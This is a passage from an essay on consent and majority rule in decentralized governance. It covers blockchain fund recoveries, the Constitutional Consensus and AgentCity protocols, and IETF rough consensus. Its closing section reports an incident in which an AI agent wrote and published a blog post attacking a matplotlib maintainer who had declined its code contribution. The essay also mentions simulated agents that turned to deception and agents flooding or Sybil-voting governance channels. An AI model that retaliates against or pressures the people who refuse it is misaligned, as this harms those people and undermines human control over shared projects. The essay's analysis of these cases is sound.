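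The vote closed on 29 May with 90.9 per cent in favour. Another 1.5 per cent abstained and 7.2 per cent did not take part, which leaves about 0.4 per cent against. Shortly before it closed, Crypto Valley Journal reported that exchanges such as Coinbase and OKX controlled most of the stake that had not voted. Token holders who disagreed with their validator had as little as two days to move their stake to another.

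The Foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral, but it lent Cetus money for repayments and held two of the six keys to the recovery wallet. Cetus and the auditor OtterSec held two each. Voters could not use the ballot to lift the freeze, because a no vote only rejected the transfer. Four Pillars asks whether a network can be called censorship-resistant if its validators and foundation can freeze an account so quickly. Crypto Valley Journal adds that a government might ask the Foundation to silence someone else in the same way.

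Still, a vote before the freeze would probably have come too late. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 emergency interventions in detail. Small groups of key-holders typically took about 30 minutes to contain the damage, committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and formal votes took days or weeks. They also cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks, which found that 16 had working freeze functions and another 19 could add them with small changes.

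It seems reasonable to let a few people freeze funds quickly and to require a wider decision before anyone moves them. But the freeze needs an end date, or the holder may lose the money permanently without any such decision. A freeze can also lead to pressure to take the funds. In late October 2026, thieves stole tokens from Polymarket, a betting platform, and Binance, an exchange. Operators on the Polygon blockchain then blocked addresses containing 70.49 million POL, worth about $6.5 million. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) reports that the attacker offered validators cash to lift the block. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* explains that the block list may also miss some kinds of transaction. A member of Polygon Labs' support team therefore proposed a hard fork to return the tokens, as an exception that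 should not become a general mechanism.

### Software, published rules and the holder's agreement

People who defend or attack these decisions often treat three separate matters as one.

| Case | What the software permitted | What the published rules provided | What the holder had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | The DAO's program paid the same share repeatedly, but Ethereum's software let nobody take it back | The DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description in words | The DAO's code, at most |
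| Juno | The distribution paid each qualifying address, and votes could change settings but not balances | A cap of 50,000, in wording that changed, and an exclusion for exchanges | A chain that token holders govern by vote |
| Sui | Cetus's faulty check paid the attacker, and validators could block an address but not sign for it | Validators could vote on upgrades, but the rules for this vote came after the theft | Nothing specific about losing funds |

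In all three cases the majority needed new software to move the tokens, so the holder could not have found that power in the existing code. Sui's freeze is different, since the deny list was there for anyone to read. But being able to discover a power is weaker than agreeing to it, and few blockchain users read validators' configuration files.

Juno's published rules are the least clear. CoinDesk's *Juno's Proposal 16 Vote Is a Watershed for Blockchain Governance* (2022) concludes from archived copies of the distribution page that somebody added the limit of one distribution "per person or entity" after the page first appeared in August 2021. If this happened after the tokens went out, CCN could not have broken the rule by collecting at 52 addresses. The exclusion for exchanges did not obviously apply either, because Proposal 20 describes it as covering exchanges' validators and the people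 who staked with them, and CCN had staked other people's money from its own addresses.

CCN used Juno's voting system to propose its compromises, which suggests that it accepted the system for some purposes. This does not show that CCN accepted the loss of its tokens, just as defending yourself in court does not show that you agree with the judgment.

### The code as the whole agreement

In June 2016, somebody claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the attacker had done nothing The DAO's code forbade, and that everyone who invested had accepted that code. Many supporters of Ethereum Classic disliked the theft but thought that reversing it would do more harm, because if people can correct a ledger for good reasons, they can also do so for bad ones. This concern is serious because a holder can plan around a fixed rule, even a harsh one, but cannot easily predict what a future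 majority will find outrageous.

The argument is weak as an account of consent, though. Neither the investors nor the people who wrote the split function knew that it would pay one member many times over. Under Singh's criteria, valid consent requires true beliefs about what one is agreeing to. If the code takes precedence over everything its developers and users believed about it, the investors consented to a program that none of them had understood.

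The argument also has trouble explaining why The DAO's code should bind people but the forked Ethereum code should not. Ethereum's miners had never promised to run one version of the software forever, and when they installed another, the technology allowed that too. A supporter of the old chain can object only by appealing to an expectation or a promise outside the code.

Juno is a better case for this view, because nobody broke into anything. The distribution worked as its programmers wrote it, and they could have checked for linked addresses or required recipients to identify themselves. CCN could reasonably say that the community was changing the terms of a gift after delivering it.

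### A community's power over its own record

Defenders of the majorities reply that a token exists only in the record, and that nobody has a right to make other people's computers maintain a particular version of that record. On this view, if most operators no longer want to recognise the attacker's balance, they may stop. *Privacy is Fungibility* partly supports this position, arguing that tokens on public blockchains resemble credit more than cash because the ledger's governing majority can revoke them.

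The reply justifies too much, because it would equally allow a majority to take the savings of an unpopular but innocent member. CoinDesk quotes Tor Bair, the founder of another blockchain, on a hypothetical vote to move everybody's coins into one wallet. He offers the reassurance that validators would still have to agree to carry it out. That practical safeguard protects the innocent member only if the validators are unwilling. The power to maintain a record also doesn't confer ownership of what it records, just as clerks who can alter a land register don't thereby own the land.

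It is also hard to say who the community is. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the Ethereum fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. This seems fair given Carbonvote's turnout. On the Arbitrum network in April 2026, a Security Council of 12 decided. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine of them voted to move about $71 million of ether, which they linked to a theft, into a frozen wallet.

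Even validators may not exercise much judgement. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, interviewed seven operators who run computers for Juno and similar networks. Several said they seldom or never check the code they install. One had run upgrades that altered balances, thought objecting would have made no difference, and said objectors usually ended up in more trouble than those who kept quiet. The sample is small and comes from one family of blockchains, and at least half of the operators in a related survey still thought blockchains should be unchangeable. But the interviews suggest that installing an upgrade is poor evidence that the operator approved of it.

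In Juno the voters also had a financial interest in finding against CCN. Its tokens would go to a fund or contract that all the other holders controlled, and it would lose its influence over later votes. Excluding interested parties would not have helped, because that would have excluded practically everyone.

### Why a thief's refusal should not count

The most persuasive defence of the Ethereum and Sui decisions rests on who owned the money rather than on majority support. If the money in the two Sui wallets belonged to Cetus's depositors, returning it infringed none of the attacker's rights, so the attacker's consent was not needed. A unanimity rule would reward theft if it let thieves veto the return of stolen goods.

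A consent rule should therefore leave some people out of the affected set even though a change plainly affects them. The attacker had a great deal to lose from the recovery but was not entitled to keep the money. So the definition of the affected set has to depend on entitlement, as the definition of coercion already does.

Saying that "a thief's refusal does not count" doesn't resolve the difficulty, because we must first know who the thief is, and that depends on who owns what. Suppose a fault in the warehouse's software gives the bakery the brewery's seven o'clock slot. The brewery should be able to get it back without the bakery's consent. But if the bakery says the two agents had agreed to swap, calling it a thief just repeats the brewery's side of the dispute.

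The three cases differ greatly in how strong the rival claim to the money was. In Sui, the depositors had a clear claim, and nobody seriously argued that the attacker had earned their money by finding a faulty check. In Ethereum, the investors' claim was good but contested, because The DAO's terms gave priority to the code. Anyone who favours returning the money has to hold that the investors' shared understanding of the fund outweighed that clause. I think most people would accept this, but it is a judgement about property and contracts, and the number of poll voters or miners in favour could not settle it.

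The Juno dispute was about whether CCN owned its tokens, and the community's answer changed. It first treated the tokens as the proceeds of gaming, whether or not the holder had intended it. Six weeks later it treated them as a payment to an ineligible business. Either could be a good reason, but changing the reason while keeping the conclusion gives the impression that the majority decided first and looked for grounds afterwards. If CCN really did hold the tokens for its clients, the people who lost them were not the ones who had split the holdings among 52 addresses.

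A wrongdoer still has the right to refuse when others try to take what is rightfully theirs. Someone who steals a car does not lose their house. Proposal 16 was consistent with this principle because it left CCN the 50,000 tokens that even its opponents thought it was due, but Proposal 20 violated the principle. An accused holder is also entitled to notice, a hearing and a decision by people who do not profit from the verdict, because the accusation may be false. A network could freeze a disputed balance for a fixed period and send the ownership question to an outside arbitrator whom the members chose before the dispute arose.

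### Leaving with a copy of the ledger

Another argument that these decisions were compatible with consent is that anyone can copy a public blockchain and carry on under the old rules. If nobody has to follow the majority, those who stay have chosen to. One operator told Lynham and Goodell in a 2025 interview, "If you disagree, you can always exit."

Ethereum comes closest to making this true. Buterin's announcement included the setting dissenters needed to follow the old branch, and everyone who held ordinary ether before the fork held tokens on both branches afterwards. A dissenter could support Ethereum Classic without giving up anything on the main chain. Political communities almost never offer such good terms, because people who secede cannot take a complete copy of the country with them.

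The terms were much worse for the person whose balance the majority had changed. The attacker's tokens on Ethereum Classic were worth $0.60 each, while ether on the main branch sold for more than $10. This left the attacker with about $2.2 million instead of at least $36 million. That loss was no injustice to a thief, but an innocent holder would have lost the same share, so the right to leave cannot make up for a wrongful seizure.

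The gap opened because a fork copies only the record. A company that promises to redeem each of its tokens for a dollar can keep that promise on only one branch. Exchanges, programmers and shops also have to decide which branch to support, and each has a reason to pick the one it expects the others to pick. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would concentrate its resources on the new branch. On a smaller chain, holders who reject the change may have no working branch to move to. CoinDesk expected few users to remain on an unforked Juno, which would have made it financially risky for validators to keep running it. In the warehouse, the brewery could copy the timetable and restore its old slot, but the loading bay would still run on the other four companies' version.

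Holders can also leave by selling their tokens. Juno's holders had to wait 28 days to withdraw staked tokens. The seizure came 50 days after the vote on Proposal 16 ended, so CCN apparently had time to withdraw its tokens, but it left them staked. Polkachu had said that it would not regard the holder as hostile as long as the holder did not withdraw, so an attempt to leave might well have brought the seizure forward. A right to leave that depends on speed is most useful to people who expect to be accused, such as the Sui attacker, who got about $60 million out before the freeze.

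Networks can also penalize operators who refuse a change. The Gnosis blockchain forked on 22 December 2025 to recover $9.4 million taken in another theft. *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty* (Barbosa, 2025) reports that the network's official account told the remaining operators a day later to upgrade or face penalties. They could lose rewards or, in extreme cases, some of the tokens they had staked. Whether this is coercion depends on what the operators had agreed to. The penalty held them to their agreement if they had signed up to follow whatever version the majority adopted, but if they had signed up to maintain a ledger that nobody could alter, it punished them for doing so.

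Exit restrains majorities to some extent, because a community that seizes tokens too readily will drive away investors and lower the price of its own tokens. *Privacy is Fungibility* argues that fear of damaging trust is the main reason such seizures are rare. This protects holders as a group, but a single unpopular holder can lose everything without frightening the rest. The paper's interviews also suggest that few people leave even after a ledger is rewritten. The operator who said that one can always exit had never left over a disagreement. He had usually voted with the majority, and said that what he would do if two-thirds of the community went the other way was "a tricky question".

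## Majority rule adopted by prior agreement: Constitutional Consensus, AgentCity and the IETF

In the Ethereum, Juno and Sui disputes, the people who lost tokens had never clearly agreed that a majority could take them. If they had, much of the objection would disappear. The main proposal for reconciling consent with majority rule is therefore to have everyone consent once to the rules and let majorities decide the rest.

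### Consent in two stages

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock divided collective choice into two stages. First, everyone who will live under a constitution agrees to it. Ordinary decisions then follow whatever rule it sets, which may be majority rule. Members who lose a vote have still consented in one sense, because they accepted the procedure and the risk of losing.

People who can't agree on a particular lorry may still agree on a rule for lorries, because they don't know which side of later disputes they will be on. The brewery might object to an early slot this year and want one next year, so it has a reason to choose a rule that treats both sides fairly. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that this reasoning is weak in a society already split into blocs with predictable winners. Like the religious minority in the Sejm, a brewery that expected to lose every vote on morning slots would have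 no reason to accept simple majority rule. An agent with a record of past bookings could estimate fairly well how often a proposed rule would go against its principal, which could make founding agreements harder to reach.

### Latecomers, and agents that nobody asked

The founders sign the constitution, but others arrive later. Locke would have said that these later arrivals give tacit consent by staying. David Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

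Hanna Pitkin, in her essays on obligation and consent in the 1960s, went further than the objection that such consent is meaningless. If nobody can avoid giving it, she argued, the duty to obey must depend instead on whether the government deserves consent. On her view, a network's authority over latecomers depends on whether its rules are good, not on the fact that they joined.

How much this matters depends on how the latecomer joined. A cheesemaker who rents a unit in the warehouse's third year, reads the rules and signs them has given express consent, although they could not negotiate and may have had no other warehouse to go to. If a software supplier instead enrols the cheesemaker's agent during a routine update, the cheesemaker has agreed to nothing, and the agent's participation can't replace the cheesemaker's consent.

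The agent is like Hume's passenger, since somebody deployed it without asking it and it can't leave. Only the owner's consent is missing if current models have no claim to a say in how people govern them. But if a later system had such a claim, its obedience would be even weaker evidence of consent than residence is for people, because its developers would have trained it to comply.

### How Constitutional Consensus amends itself

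*Constitutional Consensus* (Keidar, Lewis-Pye and Shapiro, 2025) combines both stages in one protocol. It is designed for groups such as community banks and cooperatives, whose members know one another and run the software on their own phones. Each person has one vote, whereas voting power on Juno and Sui depends on tokens.

A constitution is a triple (P, σ, Δ), where P is the set of n participants. The supermajority σ is a fraction of at least one half and less than one, and a decision needs more than σn participants. The timeout Δ is the longest message delay that members should expect once the network is working normally. All the founders must sign the first constitution. After that, the members can amend all three parts through the same protocol that orders their ordinary transactions. Most earlier protocols that allowed membership changes left the decision to an outside authority.

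A revision from February 2026, with Talmon as a fourth author, sets out how members vote. Members state what they would like each part of the constitution to be, without anyone having to draft a proposal. At a fixed time, such as midnight every Tuesday, their devices submit the latest votes they have collected. Each device then applies the same rules to the same votes and arrives at the same new constitution.

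| Part | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Participants, P | A person joins or stays if more than σn current members vote yes. A newcomer must also agree. |
| Supermajority, σ | It rises to the highest value σ′ for which more than σ′n members want σ′ or more. Otherwise it falls to the lowest value that more than σn members consider high enough. |
| Timeout, Δ | If the median vote is above the current value, the devices discard the f highest votes and take the median of the rest. They do the reverse if it is below. |

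Here f = (2σ − 1)n is the number of faulty or fake members the constitution can tolerate. When an amendment passes, the old membership stops ordinary business, confirms the result and announces it to the old and new members. They then start again under the new constitution.

### One amendment in the warehouse

Suppose the five companies set up their network with σ = 0.6. A decision needs more than three of them, so four must agree, and the network tolerates one faulty member. The earlier quorum calculation gave the same numbers.

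The brewery would feel safer under unanimity, which requires σ to be at least 0.8. All five companies must vote for 0.8 or more to make that change, so the florist can block it by voting for 0.6. Lowering σ is easier. If every company except the brewery votes for 0.5, σ falls to 0.5, and from the following week any three companies can pass an amendment. The network would then be less reliable, because at σ = 0.5 it tolerates no faulty members.

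This method of changing σ is called the h-rule, after the h-index, which ranks academics by citations. It stops a few members from imposing a stricter threshold on the rest, and it lets members relax the threshold only with the level of support the current threshold requires. If the founders had started with unanimity, the brewery could have blocked any later reduction. A member with unusual interests should therefore bargain before it signs.

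Now suppose the cheesemaker applies while σ is still 0.6. Four yes votes and its own agreement are enough to admit it. The protocol requires the newcomer's agreement for a practical reason, since members who never respond could halt the network. With six members, σn is 3.6, so four votes still carry a decision. The brewery used to need one ally to block an amendment and now needs two, so the majority has weakened its position without changing σ.

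The timeout rule guards against sabotage. If Δ is 10 seconds and the votes are 10, 15, 15, 20 and 600, the devices discard the 600 and set Δ to 15. They would also discard the 600 if it came from a member who needed the time because of a terrible connection.

The two versions of the paper differ on expulsion. In the September 2025 version, any change of membership needs signatures from a supermajority, so four companies could expel the brewery. If the rule were unanimity, the brewery would have to sign its own expulsion. In the February version, a member stays only if a supermajority votes yes, so two of the five companies could expel the brewery by withholding their votes, and a single company could do so if the vote had to be unanimous.

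Keidar and colleagues state that a minority of fake members can't force a change of membership. In the warehouse this holds as long as every genuine member votes yes, but one fake member and one genuine opponent could remove somebody. The September rule protects members much better, and it fits the authors' principle that the existing constitution should stand unless enough people want to change it.

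The protocol doesn't limit what a large enough majority may do to members' interests under the shared record. Members can, however, keep things off that record. Keidar and colleagues point out that grassroots social networks and currencies don't need consensus. The other members of a community bank could expel the florist, but they couldn't reassign coins that the florist holds on a separate grassroots platform. An expelled or dissatisfied member can also found another network, but can't duplicate a shared physical resource such as a loading bay.

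Keidar and colleagues prove that the protocol is safe and eventually makes progress, as long as each constitution the members adopt has no more faulty members than its σ allows. They present the basic version in 25 lines of pseudocode. They leave simulations for later, so there is no evidence yet about how groups would use the amendment rules.

The members can't change these rules through the protocol either. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026), extends the idea to a constitution that also governs its own amendment. This makes self-government more complete, but protection for a minority is then only as strong as the amendment rule.

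### AgentCity's three tiers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) excludes the most important rules from the agents' vote. It is designed for AI agents with different owners that work together through contracts on a public blockchain. The agents vote on what work to do, ordinary software carries out the contracts, and people judge disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave.

| Tier of contracts | What they cover | Can agents change them? |
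|---|---|---|
| Foundational | The network's purpose and hard limits, the identities of agents and owners, and the powers of official agents | No, only people can |
| Meta-contracts | Procedures for making rules, carrying out work and judging disputes | Not in the current design |
| Operational | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Yes, by vote |

People write the first two tiers, so agents choose the work but not the standards used to judge them. For example, they can't vote to make bad reputations fade faster. Ruan and Zhang support this restriction with an earlier simulation in which 31.4 per cent of agents began to deceive others when no institution protected the reputation system.

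A proposal normally needs five sponsors, which would be everyone in the warehouse. An official agent publishes evidence about past performance. The voting agents take a straw poll to record what they want before hearing one another, then hold up to three rounds of discussion. Dissenting options stay on the ballot.

### A ranked ballot and the checks after it

Every agent ranks all the options. Copeland's method then compares each pair of options as if they were the only two, and the option that wins the most comparisons is chosen. Suppose the warehouse votes on when the bakery should load:

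| Company | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 5 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 9 a.m. |
| Paint wholesaler | 5 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 9 a.m. |
| Florist | 6 a.m. | 9 a.m. | 5 a.m. |
| Furniture maker | 6 a.m. | 5 a.m. | 9 a.m. |
| Brewery | 9 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 5 a.m. |

If only first choices counted, five and six o'clock would tie with two votes each. When the options are compared in pairs, six o'clock beats five by three votes to two and nine by four to one, so it wins. If several options had tied for the most pairwise wins, AgentCity would choose the one whose worst defeat was smallest.

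Copeland's method is good at finding a compromise like this one. But a ranking shows only the order of a voter's preferences, so the brewery's loss of £300 a month counts for no more than the florist's mild preference for six o'clock.

The vote is valid only if 60 per cent of the agents take part. This quorum is a minimum turnout, whereas σ in Constitutional Consensus is a minimum level of support. In a network of 200 agents, 120 must vote, and if only 120 do, 61 of them (30.5 per cent of the membership) can decide between two options. Constitutional Consensus with σ set at two-thirds would require 134 to vote in favour.

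The turnout rule also gives opponents a reason not to vote. If 81 of the 200 agents oppose a proposal and the rest support it, the opponents would be outvoted if they took part, but they can defeat the proposal by staying away, because 119 ballots are too few. Any group of just over 40 per cent of the agents therefore has an unintended veto. The veto may be only temporary, since a proposal that fails for lack of turnout can return once in amended form.

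After the vote, software checks that the winning proposal stays within budget, that some agent can do the work, that the proposal respects the separation of powers and that its tasks fit together. An official agent then fills in a standard contract, and another check compares every term with the approved proposal and stops the contract if any differ. These checks would catch a clerk that changed six o'clock to five, but they don't test whether the brewery had agreed to either time.

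### Who consented to the top tier

AgentCity's founders write the top tier of rules before other owners arrive. Owners who register an agent and pay a deposit presumably accept those rules as they stand. A panel of human adjudicators can later amend them if at least five members take part, and no one whose own agents are involved may sit on the panel.

That exclusion makes sense for verdicts but less sense for constitutional amendments, because it keeps out the people who will have to live under them. An owner who joined under one constitution could later be bound by another that it had no part in writing. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier and broader account of the same approach, acknowledges that more theory is needed on when such decisions command every participant's assent.

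When Ruan and Zhang described AgentCity in April 2026, they had completed pilots with five agents and simulated contracts, but their main experiments were still running. The pilots reproduced the temptation to overuse a common resource, and different systems of rules produced measurably different results. The pilots don't show how the voting would work among hundreds of agents with rival owners.

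The main experiment runs 200 agents for 200 rounds under four systems, from no rules to the complete design, with ten runs of each. A second uses up to 1,000 agents. Ruan and Zhang published their predictions in advance, and the results that would refute them, which will make the findings easier to trust. One prediction is weak, however. They expect more than half of eligible agents to take part in making rules, but with 55 per cent turnout in every vote, that prediction would hold and no proposal would pass.

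### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to avoid deciding by majority. It has no formal members, so it would be hard to define who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the alternative, rough consensus. Participants must consider and answer every serious objection, but they need not change the proposal to satisfy the objector. The working group's chair judges whether the answer is good enough, and the objector can appeal.

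A chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. To see where a discussion should start, the chair may ask supporters of each option to hum. A show of hands would give the same information, but people might mistake it for a vote.

Two of Resnick's examples show that the number of supporters matters little. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the other, a handful of experts agree on a well-tested algorithm and answer a colleague who prefers a more elegant one. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, many from the same company, to send messages supporting it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, so the experts' choice stands.

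Under the IETF's approach, four companies in the warehouse could not simply outvote the brewery's complaint that an overrunning lorry would block the yard. They would have to answer it, perhaps by showing that the bakery's lorries always leave by half past six. The neighbour would also do better than under the other designs, because the IETF requires an answer even to an objection from an outsider who raises it once and disappears. The neighbour could get an answer without an agent, a vote or a place on anybody's list.

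But under rough consensus, the brewery and the neighbour would only have a right to have their objections answered. The brewery would have to persuade the chair that its reason is good, whereas under a consent rule it could refuse without giving one. Rough consensus is easier to accept at the IETF, where a company that dislikes a standard is free not to implement it, although its customers may make that expensive. The neighbour has no similar way to avoid the noise of the lorry.

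Resnick also rejects deals in which people drop their objections in exchange for something else, because the technical fault remains. The earlier bargain, in which the bakery compensated the brewery for its loss, is still acceptable if that loss is the only problem, because the brewery is entitled to accept it for a price. But if the brewery had objected that early lorries endanger pedestrians, paying it to drop the objection would not protect them.

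Resnick acknowledges that the IETF does not always work as he recommends. An older IETF rule gave priority to the group's "dominant view". *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a comment on an earlier draft, objected that he was changing the organisation's practice, not just clarifying it. His account is therefore better evidence of how the rule ought to work than of how often chairs follow it.

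### Cheap identities

A person who can create fake members can usually win a vote. To keep fake members out, Keidar and colleagues admit only newcomers whom the existing members know and have verified. They choose σ so that any fakes who get in can't force a change without the support of most genuine members.

With 100 members, of whom 33 are fake, σ should be 0.665, so that a decision needs 67 votes. To pass a change, the fakes would need the votes of 34 of the 67 genuine members. The genuine members can reach 67 without the fakes only if they all agree. A higher σ protects against more fakes but makes obstruction easier. At σ = 0.75, the network is safe from forced changes even if 50 members are fake, but a decision needs 76 votes, so the 50 fakes can block everything.

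Personal acquaintance works less well for AI agents, because a company can run a thousand copies of an agent, each with its own key and a plausible history. AgentCity therefore requires a deposit for every agent and traces each one to an owner. Yet it gives every agent one vote, so an owner who pays deposits for ten agents gets ten votes. Since the network already records who owns which agent, it could give each owner one vote instead, but it would then have to check that one person or company wasn't voting through several shell companies.

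AgentCity also looks for groups of agents whose rankings are unusually similar, and delays a proposal if such a group could decide it. This works best on long ballots, where rankings are less likely to match by chance. With only five options there are 120 possible rankings, so if 100 agents ranked them at random, about 40 pairs would match exactly. Real agents will match far more often because many run on the same model or share an interest. Five bakeries that all want early slots might be flagged for collusion, while someone who controls several agents could avoid detection by having them agree on the first choice and shuffle the rest.

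### Cheap objections

Rough consensus is much less vulnerable to fake identities, because a thousand copies of one objection count as one. But someone has to read and answer every distinct objection. If an agent needs ten seconds to write an objection and a chair needs ten minutes to judge it, an hour of writing creates 60 hours of work for the chair. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking system that works for a few agents may fail at scale, as agents learn to get ahead of others by flooding the channel. Anyone who wanted to keep the old timetable could block the change by submitting new objections faster than the chair could read them.

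The defence in Resnick's second example would also fail against language models. The chair could tell that the hundred people had been recruited because they had nothing to say when questioned, but a language model will always produce an answer.

Agents could answer objections with as little effort as they raise them, but this creates the opposite danger, that a valid objection is dismissed. The bakery's agent could write a fluent reply to the brewery's real complaint, and a tired chair might accept it. Another agent could serve as chair, but it would have to recognise one sound objection among hundreds of plausible ones, and the network would need evidence that it could do this before relying on it.

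A network could still keep most of the rule by making objections easier to check. The IETF's motto pairs rough consensus with "running code", and the network could similarly require an objecting agent to submit a test that ordinary software can run, such as a day's bookings that would leave two lorries in the bay at once. Software could also group objections about the same problem and reopen an answered one only when somebody supplies new facts. This would work well for faults in a timetable but badly for the neighbour's complaint about noise, which no program can confirm by running the timetable.

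Other remedies make it harder to object. One is a deposit that the objector loses if the chair finds the objection frivolous, but this might deter a poor objector with a good case. A limit of, say, three open objections per person is fairer. It requires the network to verify who people are, but the neighbour could prove an address to the warehouse once without becoming a member. With such a limit, rough consensus could probably work among agents, as long as people or well-tested software made the final judgement and could read all the objections.

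### What majorities may not decide

| Design | Out of the majority's reach | Who has the final say there |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Consensus | Enrolling people without their agreement; raising σ without matching support; the amendment rules themselves | The newcomer; a larger majority; nobody within the protocol |
| AgentCity | The network's purpose, its voting procedure and the standards for judging agents | People, including the adjudicators |
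| IETF | Dismissing an objection that nobody has answered | The chair, and then those who hear appeals |

None of these designs lets the brewery decide whether to accept a lorry that blocks its yard, which is the decision that matters most to it. In Constitutional Consensus a large enough majority can impose the lorry, in AgentCity a bare majority of those voting can, and at an IETF-style meeting the chair can allow it once the others have given good reasons.

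Agreeing to the rules could protect the brewery if the rules listed changes that require the affected company's signature, and if only that company could waive the requirement. The founders would have to include this requirement at the start, while the brewery can still refuse to sign, and extend it to companies that join later, which have less bargaining power.

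## AI agents that pressed or bypassed people who had not agreed

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had refused its contribution to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The library's code is shared state that many people rely on but only a few maintainers may change. Shambaugh had a recognised right to refuse the contribution, and the agent tried to punish him for doing so.

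### The matplotlib dispute

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer unattended. On 10 February it proposed replacing one numerical function with another that ran 24 to 36 per cent faster, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had set the task aside for human beginners. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing the task than doing it himself would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The project also required a person to take part in any new contribution, to limit its volunteers' workload.

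The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the refusal under "Obstacle encountered" and the post under "Counterattack". It calls Shambaugh a hypocrite for merging his own 25 per cent improvement but closing the agent's 36 per cent one. The 36 per cent figure came from measurements in Shambaugh's description of the task. The agent also posted a link under the closed proposal with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) reproduces.

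The agent later wrote in a post, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that it had "crossed a line", but the attack stayed online. Matplotlib's maintainers did not accept the code. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected the code from anyone. The attack still did some damage, since about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had read its blog but not his.

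The operator came forward anonymously some days later. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints Shambaugh's fourth post about the incident, quotes the operator's account. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, as a kind of social experiment. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

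The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Another of Shambaugh's posts, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It is therefore unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the operator could still have given a short order. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that there was no agent at all. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent's GitHub account went quiet after Shambaugh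 asked for the agent to be shut down. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

Shambaugh described the attack as an attempt to bully his project into accepting code. Whether it was coercion depends on what coercion is, and most of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Roughly, one party coerces another into agreeing when three things are true:

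1. The first party threatens to bring about some consequence if the other refuses.
2. The consequence makes refusing much less attractive, and the first party chose it partly for that reason.
3. The other party agrees, partly to avoid the consequence.

A threat that fails is therefore only attempted coercion. Nozick calls a proposal a threat if its consequence would leave the recipient worse off than the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave them better off.

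"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and one day promises not to if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick suggests using whichever of the two courses the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. By the same test, a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for money makes a threat if he demands that the addict beat somebody up first, because the addict prefers the usual sale, even though he has no right to the drugs.

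In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer ties the baseline to rights. In his account, an agreement does not bind someone if the other side's proposal was wrongful and they had no acceptable alternative to giving in. A proposal is typically wrongful because it threatens to leave the person worse off than they have a right to be. The definition of coercion used so far for the warehouse follows the first condition, that the proposal was wrongful. Jenkins and colleagues define coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, which is closer to the second.

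| Case | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| The brewery warns that lorries at five will bring a council fine | No threat, because the brewery would not impose the fine | No threat |
| The bakery says it will break its contract and take back the forklift in June unless the brewery agrees | Threat | Threat, and coercion if the brewery gives in because it cannot hire another forklift in time |
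| The bakery has renewed the forklift loan every December and now wants the early slot in return | Threat | Hard bargain |
| The bakery stops buying beer from the brewery and asks for nothing | No threat, because there is no condition | No threat |

The two baselines give different answers about the December renewal. If past practice sets the baseline, the bakery can no longer bargain over a favour it has repeated, and companies would hesitate to lend a forklift at all. But past practice has an advantage for software because a network can calculate it from its own log, while judging entitlement means reading contracts and sometimes arguing about fairness.

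Using the log as the baseline would also make a long-standing abuse count as normal. If the brewery's lorries had blocked the florist every Friday for a year, a promise to stop in return for the florist's signature would look generous. What each party is entitled to is the better baseline for a consent rule, even though somebody has to judge it.

The entitlement test leaves a puzzle about blackmail. Suppose the brewery says it will report the bakery's noisy lorries to the council unless the bakery drops its plan. The brewery is entitled to report them, and the bakery has no right to break the noise rules in secret, so the test does not count this as coercion. The legal scholar James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer does wrong by bargaining with leverage that belongs to somebody else. Here the leverage belongs to the neighbour, who would lose the benefit of the report if the bakery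 gave in and the brewery kept quiet.

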